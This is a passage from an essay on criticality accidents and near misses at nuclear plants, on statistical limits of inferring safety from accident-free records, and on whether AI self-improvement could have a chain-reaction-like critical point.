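The main change was in the amount of work. McLaughlin and colleagues say that plants handled much less fissile material in the first decade than later, and that production and the scale of operations then grew greatly without a matching increase in attention to criticality. Calendar years were therefore a poor measure of experience. They do not give output figures, but an invented example shows how much this could matter. If output had doubled every two years from 1945, plants would have processed about ten times as much material in the seven years from 1958 as in the previous 13. At a constant risk per kilogram, one accident in the first period would correspond to about ten in the second, so six would be no surprise.

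Kilograms are an imperfect measure too. If nothing accumulates between batches, a thousand batches that are each too small to go critical in any vessel add many kilograms to the record but almost no experience of the hazard. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the clean first decade partly to the small scale of individual operations, so some of the early safe record came from work in which an accident was barely possible.

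A forecaster in 1958 could have found more worrying evidence outside the plants. By the end of 1957, American laboratories had already had 16 accidents with critical experiments and research reactors. The laboratories' accident rate did not apply directly to plants, but the accidents showed that trained people could misjudge what a system would do.

The most relevant evidence was secret. Mayak had its third process accident on 2 January 1958, five months before the first American one. The 1989 edition of the review still described only eight process accidents, none of them Russian. There had been at least 20 by then, so a Western specialist who relied on that edition would have missed at least 12.

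### Why accidents became rarer

Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all process vessels in Soviet plants had an unfavourable geometry, because large, wide vessels allowed more production. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the plants had replaced more than 95% of them with favourable ones by 1968. The accident record fits well with the idea that this change lowered the accident rate. Soviet plants had ten accidents by the end of 1965, and Soviet and Russian plants have had only three since. Those three involved an improvised transfer, metal ingots and misshapen flat tanks, not the routine use of a wide solution vessel.

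McLaughlin and colleagues name two other large expenses that managers accepted after the early accidents. They hired full-time specialists to prevent criticality, and they paid for more measurements of critical masses. Some plants also put neutron absorbers in vessels that had to stay large. The specialists could consult compilations of critical-mass data, which first appeared in the late 1950s, and national standards, which followed in the mid-1960s. The NCSD Education Committee also cites stricter hazard assessment, better oversight and the sharing of lessons between sites.

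It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because plants adopted several at about the same time. Written guidance was not enough by itself, since the American *Nuclear Safety Guide* first came out in 1957, just before the country's six accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues also note that most accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when governments put great weight on production. Less production pressure could have reduced accidents even without better safety work.

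The causes the review found help explain why management and vessel design could make such a difference. None of the 22 accidents involved new physics or resulted from a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. Every accident had several causes, and equipment failure was at most a minor one. Specialists already knew enough to prevent the accidents, but the plants did not always apply that knowledge.

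However, the finding about calculations is narrower than it may sound. The safety analyses at Idaho and JCO were flawed because the analysts failed to consider what people and equipment might do, not because they miscalculated k. Such omissions are much harder to check for than errors in calculating k.

### Double contingency

Criticality specialists deal with this partly through the double contingency principle. The American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends designing each process so that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions. For example, a plant might limit the mass in each batch and also use a vessel in which even several batches would be subcritical. Overloading the vessel would then cause an accident only if something also went wrong with its shape.

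If two protections are each missing on one day in 100 and fail independently, both are missing on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But if the same event removes both, they are missing together on one day in 100.

Windscale had something close to this second problem, because one layer of trapped solvent defeated both protections, the small mass and the low concentration of each batch. At JCO, staff had abandoned the batch limit years before the workers also stopped using the narrow columns. Double contingency works only if someone notices that the first protection is gone and restores it before the second fails.

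It also means that an accident count leaves out most of the useful information. In the example with independent failures, exactly one protection is missing on almost two days in 100, about 200 times as often as both are missing. Staff who checked for missing protections could learn within months that something was wrong, even though the plant might go decades without an accident.

### Why accident probabilities are hard to calculate

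Multiplying failure rates like these to get the probability of an accident in a real process is the kind of calculation that McLaughlin and colleagues thought impractical after Windscale. American rules require fuel plants to make a criticality accident "highly unlikely", but a judgment that a plant meets that standard is only as reliable as the list of things that might go wrong.

There is evidence that these lists can be poor. In *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Kupferer and McComb (2013) examined updated safety evaluations for 12 operations with fissile material. They worked for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. One evaluation did not consider whether a leak from a nearby cooling system could flood a container. Another assumed, without giving a reason, that workers would never bring more than three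 containers together. A third relied on keeping out materials that slow neutrons, but no rule limited them, and the packaging commonly used there was made of polyethylene, which slows neutrons.

Mistakes like these can matter more than the calculated probability. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in 100,000 a year, but one in 100 such analyses misses something that makes the real risk one in 100 a year. The average risk is then about one in 9,000 a year, 11 times the calculated figure. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know how often real evaluations contain such serious mistakes. Without that rate, a very low calculated probability is weak evidence that the real risk is that low.

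### Near misses at Erwin, Columbia and Los Alamos

Near misses could provide some of the information that the accident count leaves out. Three American cases since 2000 show how they do this in practice and why they often fail to.

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, published the following year, workers had drained some filters to move an unused glovebox, and then failed to reseal the system tightly. During the next transfer, solution leaked into the glovebox and through its drains onto the floor, which had an elevator pit. If more had escaped, the solution could have gone critical in either the glovebox or the pit, and the transfer contained more than enough for this to happen. A criticality accident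 would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause acute illness or death.

Workers had already reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times. Their supervisors assumed it was left over from early tests with natural uranium, which is far less dangerous, and did not investigate fully. So people at Erwin saw a specific warning before the near miss, as people at several other plants had before accidents. Afterwards the company removed the glovebox, filled the pit with concrete and looked for similar problems elsewhere in the plant.

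Outsiders could not have learned much from the spill at the time. Sixteen months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007) announced the release of documents about it, including an order to the company. The regulator was then reviewing what it disclosed about certain fuel plants. A count of near misses based on public records in 2006 would have been too low.

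In the near miss at Westinghouse's fuel plant near Columbia, South Carolina, uranium built up gradually in a scrubber. The plant makes fuel from low-enriched uranium, and the scrubber washes particles and chemicals out of its waste gas. In May 2016, workers opened the scrubber for its annual cleaning and found about 197 kg of solid material, which they believed contained little uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) reports that a later analysis put the uranium content at about 48% and the total uranium at 87.5 kg, three times the limit of 29 kg.

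Westinghouse had assumed, without testing, that only small amounts of uranium would reach the scrubber. After the cleaning, about 5 kg accumulated in six weeks. At that rate the scrubber would pass its limit in about eight months, so annual cleaning was too infrequent. The May deposit would have taken about two years to form at the same rate, which suggests that earlier cleanings had left material behind or that uranium had sometimes collected faster. The inspectors found similar untested assumptions in other safety evaluations at the plant.

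The company was slow to treat the deposit as a warning. Inspectors concluded that it had enough information by 2 June to know that it had exceeded the limit, but it did not report this until 14 July. It then authorised a restart on 20 July without checking the rest of the scrubber. Eight days later it shut the scrubber down again, and workers eventually removed another 255 kg of material from the packing inside, a section that had also exceeded its uranium limit.

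A notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) quotes the company as saying there had never been "any actual or potential health and safety consequence". The inspectors disagreed about the potential, because they found that the plant's controls could not ensure that an accident was highly unlikely and that nothing else was in place to prevent one. They did not say that the scrubber had been close to critical, and a limit normally leaves a wide margin, but the plant had not been keeping track of that margin.

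Ten years later, the same plant reported a problem with cooling-water piping, discovered on 22 April 2026, and then withdrew the report. *Nuclear Fuel Fabrication*, a WISE Uranium Project web page that follows the industry, records that a revised evaluation had found that criticality was not credible in that condition. The withdrawal may well have been right, but it also shows that a count of near misses depends on the same kind of analysis that had failed at Columbia in 2016.

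Workers at Los Alamos broke a mass limit to take a photograph. Broderick and Davis (2011), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011*, describe how a worker in the plutonium facility took several cast plutonium items out of two containers and put them together in a glovebox, where their combined mass was over the limit. The worker propped them up with a piece of angle iron meant to keep material apart.

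A second worker recognised the problem. The first worker then put the items back, although the rules said to step away and call a specialist. That rule makes sense because moving plutonium can briefly bring pieces closer together. Specialists later confirmed that the items were safe where the worker had left them. Managers planned to pause work for briefings and training, so in this case they treated a harmless event as a warning.

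The laboratory recorded 16 criticality safety infractions in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013. Kupferer and McComb suggest that the training after the photograph may have been wearing off, but people may also have been looking harder. Laboratory staff found nine of the 15 infractions in 2013, federal overseers found five and the Safety Board's staff found one. Counting only the nine gives an annual rate of 18, close to the earlier totals. Without a similar breakdown for 2011 and 2012, we can't tell how much of the rise was real.

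An infraction count also leaves out cases where the limit itself is wrong. In 2007, the laboratory found that the approved loading of some storage rooms could lead to a critical configuration. Filling those rooms as the rules allowed would not have counted as an infraction.

Kupferer and McComb had better evidence of trouble than the infractions. The laboratory had said it needed 17 criticality analysts, but it had two full-time analysts, two part-time analysts and three part-time subcontractors. In the plutonium facility, 110 of 419 operations with fissile material had no criticality safety evaluation, and operators usually worked without written procedures in front of them. The laboratory's director paused work at the facility on 27 June 2013. Improvement was slow. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018) reports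 that the Department of Energy still rated the programme below expectations for 2016.

None of these problems affected the American record, which shows no accidents since 1978. Near misses and inspections gave a much earlier signal, but nobody could calculate the probability of an accident from it, because that required knowing how often protections failed unnoticed and what was still preventing an accident each time. The number of recorded problems can also rise because reporting has improved, or be low because inspections are poor. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that plants encourage people to report their own mistakes and put learning ahead of punishment, which would make the count more informative but probably also higher.

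### Do people take a lucky escape as evidence of safety?

Recording near misses helps only if people draw the right conclusion from them. Dillon and Tinsley tested this with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure.

In the first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar for the near miss and the success but significantly different for the failure. So participants judged the manager largely by the outcome, even when luck had helped produce it.

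Further studies tested whether near misses changed what people did. In one, Dillon and Tinsley had participants make daily operating decisions in a simulation, using information that included estimates of wheel damage. Two groups received the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option, probably because of the paragraph, since the briefings were otherwise the same.

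Some reassurance from a near miss can be reasonable. If a vehicle gets through several storms undamaged, storms may be less dangerous than we thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggest that the feeling comes from association, while the estimate comes from following rules. In a plant, a near miss also shows that a protection has failed, which a simple survival does not. Someone who remembers only that nobody was hurt will lower their estimate of the risk when they should raise it.

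The way people describe a near miss also seems to affect how careful others are afterwards. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from an American occupational health association, reviews research by Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague, which found that people take substantially fewer precautions when a description stresses that the safeguards worked. When it stresses luck, their level of caution does not change. The Columbia company's statement that there was no potential consequence is close to the first kind of description.

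These experiments show a bias, but they do not measure how strong it is among people who work with fissile material. Participants in a simulation do not risk their lives and have no inspector or criticality specialist to consult. The experiments also start from a near miss that the researchers have already identified. At Erwin, the supervisors thought the yellow liquid was harmless, and at Columbia the staff thought the deposit contained little uranium. They probably did not feel lucky, because they did not yet know there had been a near miss.

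## What statistics can conclude from a record with no accidents

Statisticians have two standard ways to estimate the risk of the next attempt when all they know is that a plant has done the same job n times without an accident. Both are useful, but they would have misled people at several of the plants described earlier, because the danger there changed from one attempt to the next.

### Two rules for a record of zero

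Let p be the chance of an accident in each trial. If p is the same every time and the trials do not affect each other, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make such a record unlikely, so we can ask how high p could be before the chance of the record fell to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

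p ≈ 3/n

If no accident has occurred in a number of trials, the "rule of three" gives an upper 95% bound on the risk of about three divided by that number. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommend it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of about 3%.

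Engineers use the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. According to the table, an assessor needs 300,000 uses without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and 460,000 to be 99% confident.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered a slightly different question, which is how likely an accident is on the next trial. His rule starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The safe trials then shift the weight towards low values, in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk of the next trial is the average of p under those weights:

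∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1/2, which is far too high for most industrial jobs. The starting assumption still affects the estimate however long the record grows. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half of Laplace's figure even after a very large number of trials without an accident.

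*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using what is known about the hazard, because supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting advice. It also warns that a cautious upper bound may be counterproductive in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three, because combining several of its upper bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, adding up the bounds for each step of a ten-step process will probably exaggerate the total risk.

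### Applying the rules to Novosibirsk

Before the 1997 accident at Novosibirsk, workers had pumped used etching liquid into two flat tanks up to 300 times a year for 13 years, which is at most about 3,900 transfers. For 3,900 transfers without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.08% on the risk per transfer, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of about 0.03%.

Those figures are small, but the plant made hundreds of transfers a year. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance of m more safe trials after n safe ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one accident in the next 300 transfers was 7%. At the upper bound from the rule of three, it was 21%. So even a manager who trusted these rules completely could not have called the plant safe for another year.

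The manager should not have trusted them, though, because the risk was not constant. Uranium was settling in the tanks, at an average of about 6 grams per transfer. Suppose for simplicity that every transfer left the same amount and that the tanks went critical when the deposit reached a fixed size. The risk was then zero for each of the first 3,900 transfers and 100% for the next one. Laplace's estimate would have fallen with each safe transfer, even though each one brought the tanks closer to an accident. It would have been too high for every safe transfer and far too low for the one that caused the accident.

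The real process was less regular, since the tanks were misshapen and some of the uranium was in a loose slurry. But the later bursts also fit badly with a small constant risk. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, five more bursts followed the first within about 26 hours, although staff had pumped in a boron solution to absorb neutrons. The bursts stopped only after staff circulated a concentrated lithium solution.

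The trials were not identical either, since perhaps 600 of the 3,900 transfers came before the plant's switch to more highly enriched uranium.

It is reasonable to treat trials as independent when the system returns to the same condition between them. If workers had cleaned the tanks after every transfer, 3,900 safe transfers would have been good evidence about the next one. Nobody cleaned them, so the record is more like one trial that lasted 13 years.

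### The same dispute about software

Software engineers have argued about this problem for decades, because a program can also carry information over from one use to the next. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that counts its own uses in a 16-bit number. It works 65,535 times, then the counter returns to zero and the program produces a wrong answer. Another of their examples is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for about 35,000 hours before failing in 2020.

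They also point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. Likewise, using a thousand clean tanks for a month each would have given no indication of what happens in a tank after 13 years.

Littlewood and Strigini replied to Daniels and Tudor's article in a letter, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, and Ladkin (2022) replied in a paper, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Ladkin objects that the article's examples break these conditions, so they cannot show that the mathematics is flawed.

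That is correct, but an observer who has watched 65,535 successes cannot tell from them whether the program has a faulty counter. To find out whether the conditions hold, someone has to read the code or, in the Novosibirsk case, open the tank.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates how much doubt about whether tests are independent should affect a reliability assessment. In its model, one test result can make the same result more likely on the next test. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes all of them. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing the first test then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so the tests after the first add no evidence.

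They then considered assessors who gave a 5% chance to this kind of correlation, and worked out the lowest confidence in the system consistent with their beliefs. As safe tests accumulated, this confidence rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. It fell because a very long clean record begins to favour a bad system over a good one. Even a good system that fails once in a million uses would probably fail at some point in a long enough series, whereas a bad system whose results are perfectly correlated could easily go on passing forever.

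This is a worst case, and it depends on assuming there is no chance that the system is perfect. When Salako and Zhao allowed some chance of zero risk, preliminary results were much closer to the usual calculation. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), concludes that the effect of assuming independence ranges from almost nothing to too large to ignore. Neither result covers a growing deposit, because the model in the first paper keeps the overall chance of failure constant across tests.

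### A threshold above everything tried so far

A more basic limitation is that a clean record below a threshold can't show whether the threshold exists. Suppose workers have used a vessel 100 times with up to 8 kg of material and had no accidents. One engineer thinks it would go critical at 10 kg, and another thinks it would never go critical, whatever the amount. They agree that each use has a 1% chance of some other kind of accident, so both give the clean record the same probability.

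On either view, the chance of 100 safe uses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, says how the record should change the odds between the two views:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if the threshold is at 10 kg) ÷ (chance of the record if there is no threshold)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.37/0.37, or 1, so the odds don't change. If both views seemed equally plausible before the first use, they should seem equally plausible after the hundredth. With 10,000 uses, a record with no accidents would be much less likely on both views, but the ratio would still be 1.

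The record does count against a third engineer, who expected the vessel to go critical at 6 kg. If going critical would certainly have caused an accident that people noticed, one safe use at 6 kg refutes the prediction. If going past 6 kg would cause a burst only once in 100 uses, because the material has to be stirred in a particular way, one safe use proves very little. But if the engineer were right, the chance of 300 safe uses in a row would be only about 5%, consistent with the rule of three. Repeated use therefore helps show whether the present level is safe, but it gives no information about a threshold at a higher level.

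Using 9 kg for the first time tests whether there is a threshold between 8 and 9 kg, but if there is, the test could cause an accident. Critical experiments got round this problem by testing dangerous arrangements from a distance.

Other engineers do something similar when they build a structure to withstand more stress than it will meet in service. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this works less well for software. This approach requires a known kind of stress and a system that responds smoothly as that stress increases, but software often fails because of an obscure combination of inputs.

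The likelihood ratio of 1 applies only to the accident record. Neutron counts should climb steeply as the mass approaches 10 kg if the first engineer is right, and level off if the second is. A few counts could therefore distinguish between the two views, even though thousands of safe uses could not.

### How risky is the next step?

The risk of going one step further depends on where we thought the threshold might be beforehand. Suppose engineers plan to double the scale of a system ten times, as AI developers might with computing power. They are certain that one of the doublings will cross a threshold, but each seems equally likely to be the one. The first doubling has a 1/10 risk of crossing it. If the first eight turn out to be safe, only two are left, so the ninth has a risk of 1/2.

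Suppose the engineers think that each doubling carries the same unknown risk, and they start with Laplace's assumption that every value of that risk is equally likely. They would then estimate the risk of the first doubling at 1/2. After eight safe doublings, they would estimate the risk of the ninth at 1/10.

| Safe doublings so far | Risk of the next, if a threshold lies in one of ten | Risk of the next, if each has the same unknown risk |
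|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 50% | 10% |
| 9 | 100% | 9% |

Both columns use the same record, but one estimate rises while the other falls. Someone who already knew that each doubling had a 10% risk would keep their estimate at 10%, because they would learn nothing about it from the safe steps.

The risk in the middle column rises because the engineers are certain that the threshold lies within ten doublings, so each safe doubling leaves fewer places for it to be. Without that certainty, the risk can fall even if there is a threshold. For example, the last column also describes someone who believes in a single threshold, with a chance of 1/2 that it lies in the first doubling, 1/6 in the second, 1/12 in the third, and so on without end.

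They might instead give a 50% chance to there being no threshold, and spread the other 50% evenly over the ten doublings. The first doubling then has a 5% risk of crossing a threshold. After eight safe doublings, the chance that a threshold exists has fallen from 50% to about 17%, but the risk of crossing it at the next doubling has risen to about 8%. So the engineers would be right to be more doubtful that there is a threshold and more worried about the next doubling.

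The middle column is a fair description of slow accumulation in plants such as the one at Novosibirsk. The exact numbers would differ, but the risk should rise.

The last column suits hazards like Louis Slotin's screwdriver demonstrations, where each attempt probably had a similar chance of a slip. Even after 12 safe demonstrations, Laplace's rule gives a risk of about 7% for the next one, which is high when a slip could kill someone.

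Neither column applies to Tokaimura, because the workers switched from a narrow vessel to a wide one rather than taking another step in the same series.

### Russian roulette and the Space Shuttle

The best-known criticism of relying on a safe record comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that in Russian roulette the fact that "the first shot got off safely is little comfort ...".

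The comparison to Russian roulette can describe either a constant risk or a rising one. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 1/6 chance of firing on the first pull of the trigger. If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the chance stays at 1/6. If the player spins it only once, the chance rises to 1/5 after one safe pull, and after five safe pulls the sixth is certain to fire. Safe pulls don't lower the risk in either case, because the player already knows that the gun is loaded.

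NASA also had evidence that something was wrong. On earlier Shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had not expected. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of a seal's radius, while a seal in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. The erosion also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so the next case could be three times worse. Challenger then launched in colder weather than any earlier flight.

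The number of successful Shuttle flights alone was a poor basis for NASA's confidence. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. Laplace's rule gives a risk of about 4% for the next flight, and the upper 95% bound is nearly 12%. Supporting the managers' figure by the rule of three would have taken 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for more than 800 years.

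Feynman thought that NASA could have learned more from troubles that did not end in disaster. If the chance of losing a Shuttle was not tiny, near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights, and they did. The main engines had roughly 16 serious failures in testing and use, 13 in the first half of their running time and three in the second. He took this as evidence of improvement, but still guessed at least one more surprise would come in the next equal period. That alone would mean a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine on each mission.

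### Very small risks

Even when the trials are independent and the risk is constant, a clean record cannot show in a reasonable time that the risk is very small. Littlewood and Strigini considered the requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

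If we start with no useful prior knowledge about a system, a period without failure gives only even odds that it will run as long again without one. After 1,000 safe hours, there is a 50% chance of it lasting another 1,000. For even odds of lasting a billion hours, we would first need to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Someone who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

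Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. By the 40th failure in one military control system, engineers had needed a total running time 22 times as long as the average time to failure they had reached. By the 130th failure, the total was 70 times the average reached by then. In some other large systems, a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

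In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stand by this argument but deny that it sets one numerical limit for every system. Faster computers, for example, allow far more testing, although people then have to worry whether the tests are realistic and would detect every failure. British nuclear regulators had avoided the problem by never crediting safety software with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, a plant can support a claim of that rate with 30,000 realistic, failure-free tests.

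Because so much depends on prior belief, later researchers tried to assume the worst case consistent with the beliefs an assessor can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced this approach, known as conservative Bayesian inference. As with the calculated accident probabilities discussed earlier, a modest doubt about an analysis can account for almost all of the risk. Strigini (2025) argues in workshop slides that safe operation under strict monitoring can lower the estimated risk.

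Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply the approach to self-driving vehicles. Let P be the prior probability that a system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, let s be the chance that it would have produced the safe record so far. The chance of a further safe period k times as long is then

(P + (1 − P)s^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P)s)

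Because s is unknown, the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest answer. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably not fail soon, so the worst case lies in between.

For an assessor to be 95% confident of no accidents in another period as long as the first, P has to be at least 82%. For a period five times as long, P has to be at least 92%, and for one a hundred times as long, about 95%. In that last case, the record adds almost nothing, because the assessor had to be almost as confident at the start.

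These periods measure the amount of operation, which can differ greatly from calendar time. If a fleet grows at a steady rate from nothing, a record that supports a conclusion about five times as much further driving supports it for only about one and a half times as many further years.

The formula is also valid only if the risk is constant. An engineer at Novosibirsk who trusted the drawings might have been 92% sure that the tanks could never go critical. After 13 safe years, the formula would have supported 95% confidence in another 65 safe years. It would have been wrong to apply it, because the tanks were slowly filling with uranium and the risk was not constant. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the worst-case results, but it also models failures as independent trials with a constant risk.

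*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much a safe record counts after conditions change. Its numerical example starts with 80% confidence in a self-driving vehicle's safety. After 200 safe scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old conditions raises it to only 89.9%, and further driving in the old conditions does not raise it more. This limit depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including 90% confidence in the link between the two settings.

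## Whether AI capability has a critical point like a chain reaction

A safe record cannot show whether a threshold lies above everything tried so far, so anyone who expects one needs another reason. For AI, the most developed reason is that AI systems can help build better AI systems. If each improvement led to a larger one, progress might sustain itself, much as fission does in a supercritical mass.

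### From Turing's pile to Yudkowsky's

Turing (1950) made this comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. He likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, as reactors were then called. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but grows in a large enough one. Most human minds seemed subcritical to Turing, meaning that an idea presented to them produced less than one idea in reply on average. A few seemed supercritical and could build a whole theory from one idea. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he counted the comparison among his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim it was a convincing argument.

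The average number of new ideas per idea has the same form as k, the average number of new fissions per fission, but nobody knows how to count ideas. Turing was also writing about ideas within one mind. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with him, applied similar reasoning to machines that design other machines. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

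That conclusion needs another premise. Suppose the first machine designs one that scores 10 points higher, the second designs one that scores 5 points higher than itself, the third 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The gains halve at each step, as the number of neutrons does in each generation when k = 0.5.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), an American writer on the risks of AI, turned Good's claim into a question about the returns from using thinking to improve thinking. He used Chicago Pile-1 to illustrate three possible answers. If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that is already growing. If k is well above 1, AI improves very quickly.

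The pile also shows why the speed of the loop matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because some of its neutrons were delayed. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

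According to a footnote, Yudkowsky did not intend an argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the pile's chain reaction would sustain itself, but Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a similar prediction about AI.

### How r works

Economists and AI researchers have since framed the question in a way they can try to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far.

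Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But improvements get harder to find. By the definition of r, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double the software once, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do this work, which gives

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

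At r = 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.2 each takes about 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 about 19% more. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next six go as follows:

| Doubling | Days at r = 0.8 | Days at r = 1 | Days at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 119 | 100 | 89 |
| 3 | 141 | 100 | 79 |
| 4 | 168 | 100 | 71 |
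| 5 | 200 | 100 | 63 |
| 6 | 238 | 100 | 56 |
| 7 | 283 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,249 | 700 | 508 |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doubling times would add up to about 917 days, after which the software would be infinitely efficient. That is impossible, and Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, much as the heat of a fission burst lowers k. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

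A chain reaction dies out below k = 1, but software progress below r = 1 slows down without stopping or reversing. In the r = 0.8 column, software becomes 128 times as efficient in under three and a half years. In one of Forethought's examples, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold within a year. Even slowing progress could be dangerous if the systems were already very capable at the start.

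### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r while people still do much of the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought cites a median improvement of 28% a year and estimates that the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought acknowledges that this estimate is very rough.

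Forethought also drew on estimates of r by Epoch AI, a research group. The estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Much of Forethought's final range comes from judgement. It first allowed for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better prompting and new abilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all this progress happened while computing power was growing.

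Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is based on software efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. If efficiency had grown only 1.5-fold a year, r would be about 0.5, and if it had grown 7.5-fold, r would be about 2.3. Tadepalli considers both figures plausible.

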